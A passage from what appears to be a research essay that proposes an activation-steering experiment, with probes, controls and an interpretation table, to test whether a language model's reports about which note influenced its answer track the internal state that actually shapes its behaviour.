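3. Push the activations for one note along that direction, then stop before asking any questions, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did.

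4. In one copy of the conversation, ask which note influences the model most. In another, make ordinary requests and measure how closely the model follows each note.

A simple probe may be enough for the second step. Nikankin and colleagues' best probes were small neural networks, which don't supply a single direction to push along, but their linear probes supply one for each layer and still reached 75% to 86%. The separate copies in the fourth step keep the model's answer from affecting its behaviour.

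The change in behaviour matters as much as the change in the report:

| Does the model follow the note more? | Does it call the note more influential? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The signal affects both behaviour and report |
| Yes | No | The report comes from the text or from some other state |
| No | Yes | The change affected only how the model talks about the note |
| No | No | The probe found a by-product that the model doesn't use |

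Even the first result would need controls. Pushing the note's activations in a random direction or towards an unrelated concept, such as bread, should have much less effect. If it had the same effect, the model might be naming whichever note seemed odd. The experimenter should also ask the model which note most people would consider important. If that answer changed just as much, the intervention would have made the note look more important in general, and the model wouldn't need self-knowledge to report that. Lowering the signal should have the opposite effect on both the report and the behaviour.

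A failure would be harder to interpret if the model had never learned to report what influenced its answers. The experiment would therefore be worth running on models before and after training like Zhou and colleagues', which improved such reports. If only the trained model's reports followed the signal, that would suggest the training had connected the reports to an internal state, rather than just teaching the model to guess better which notes tend to matter.

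A positive result would show that a model's statement about a note's influence can depend on the state that controls that influence. It wouldn't show that the model can predict which notes will be useful, and it wouldn't help answer the question of personal worth.
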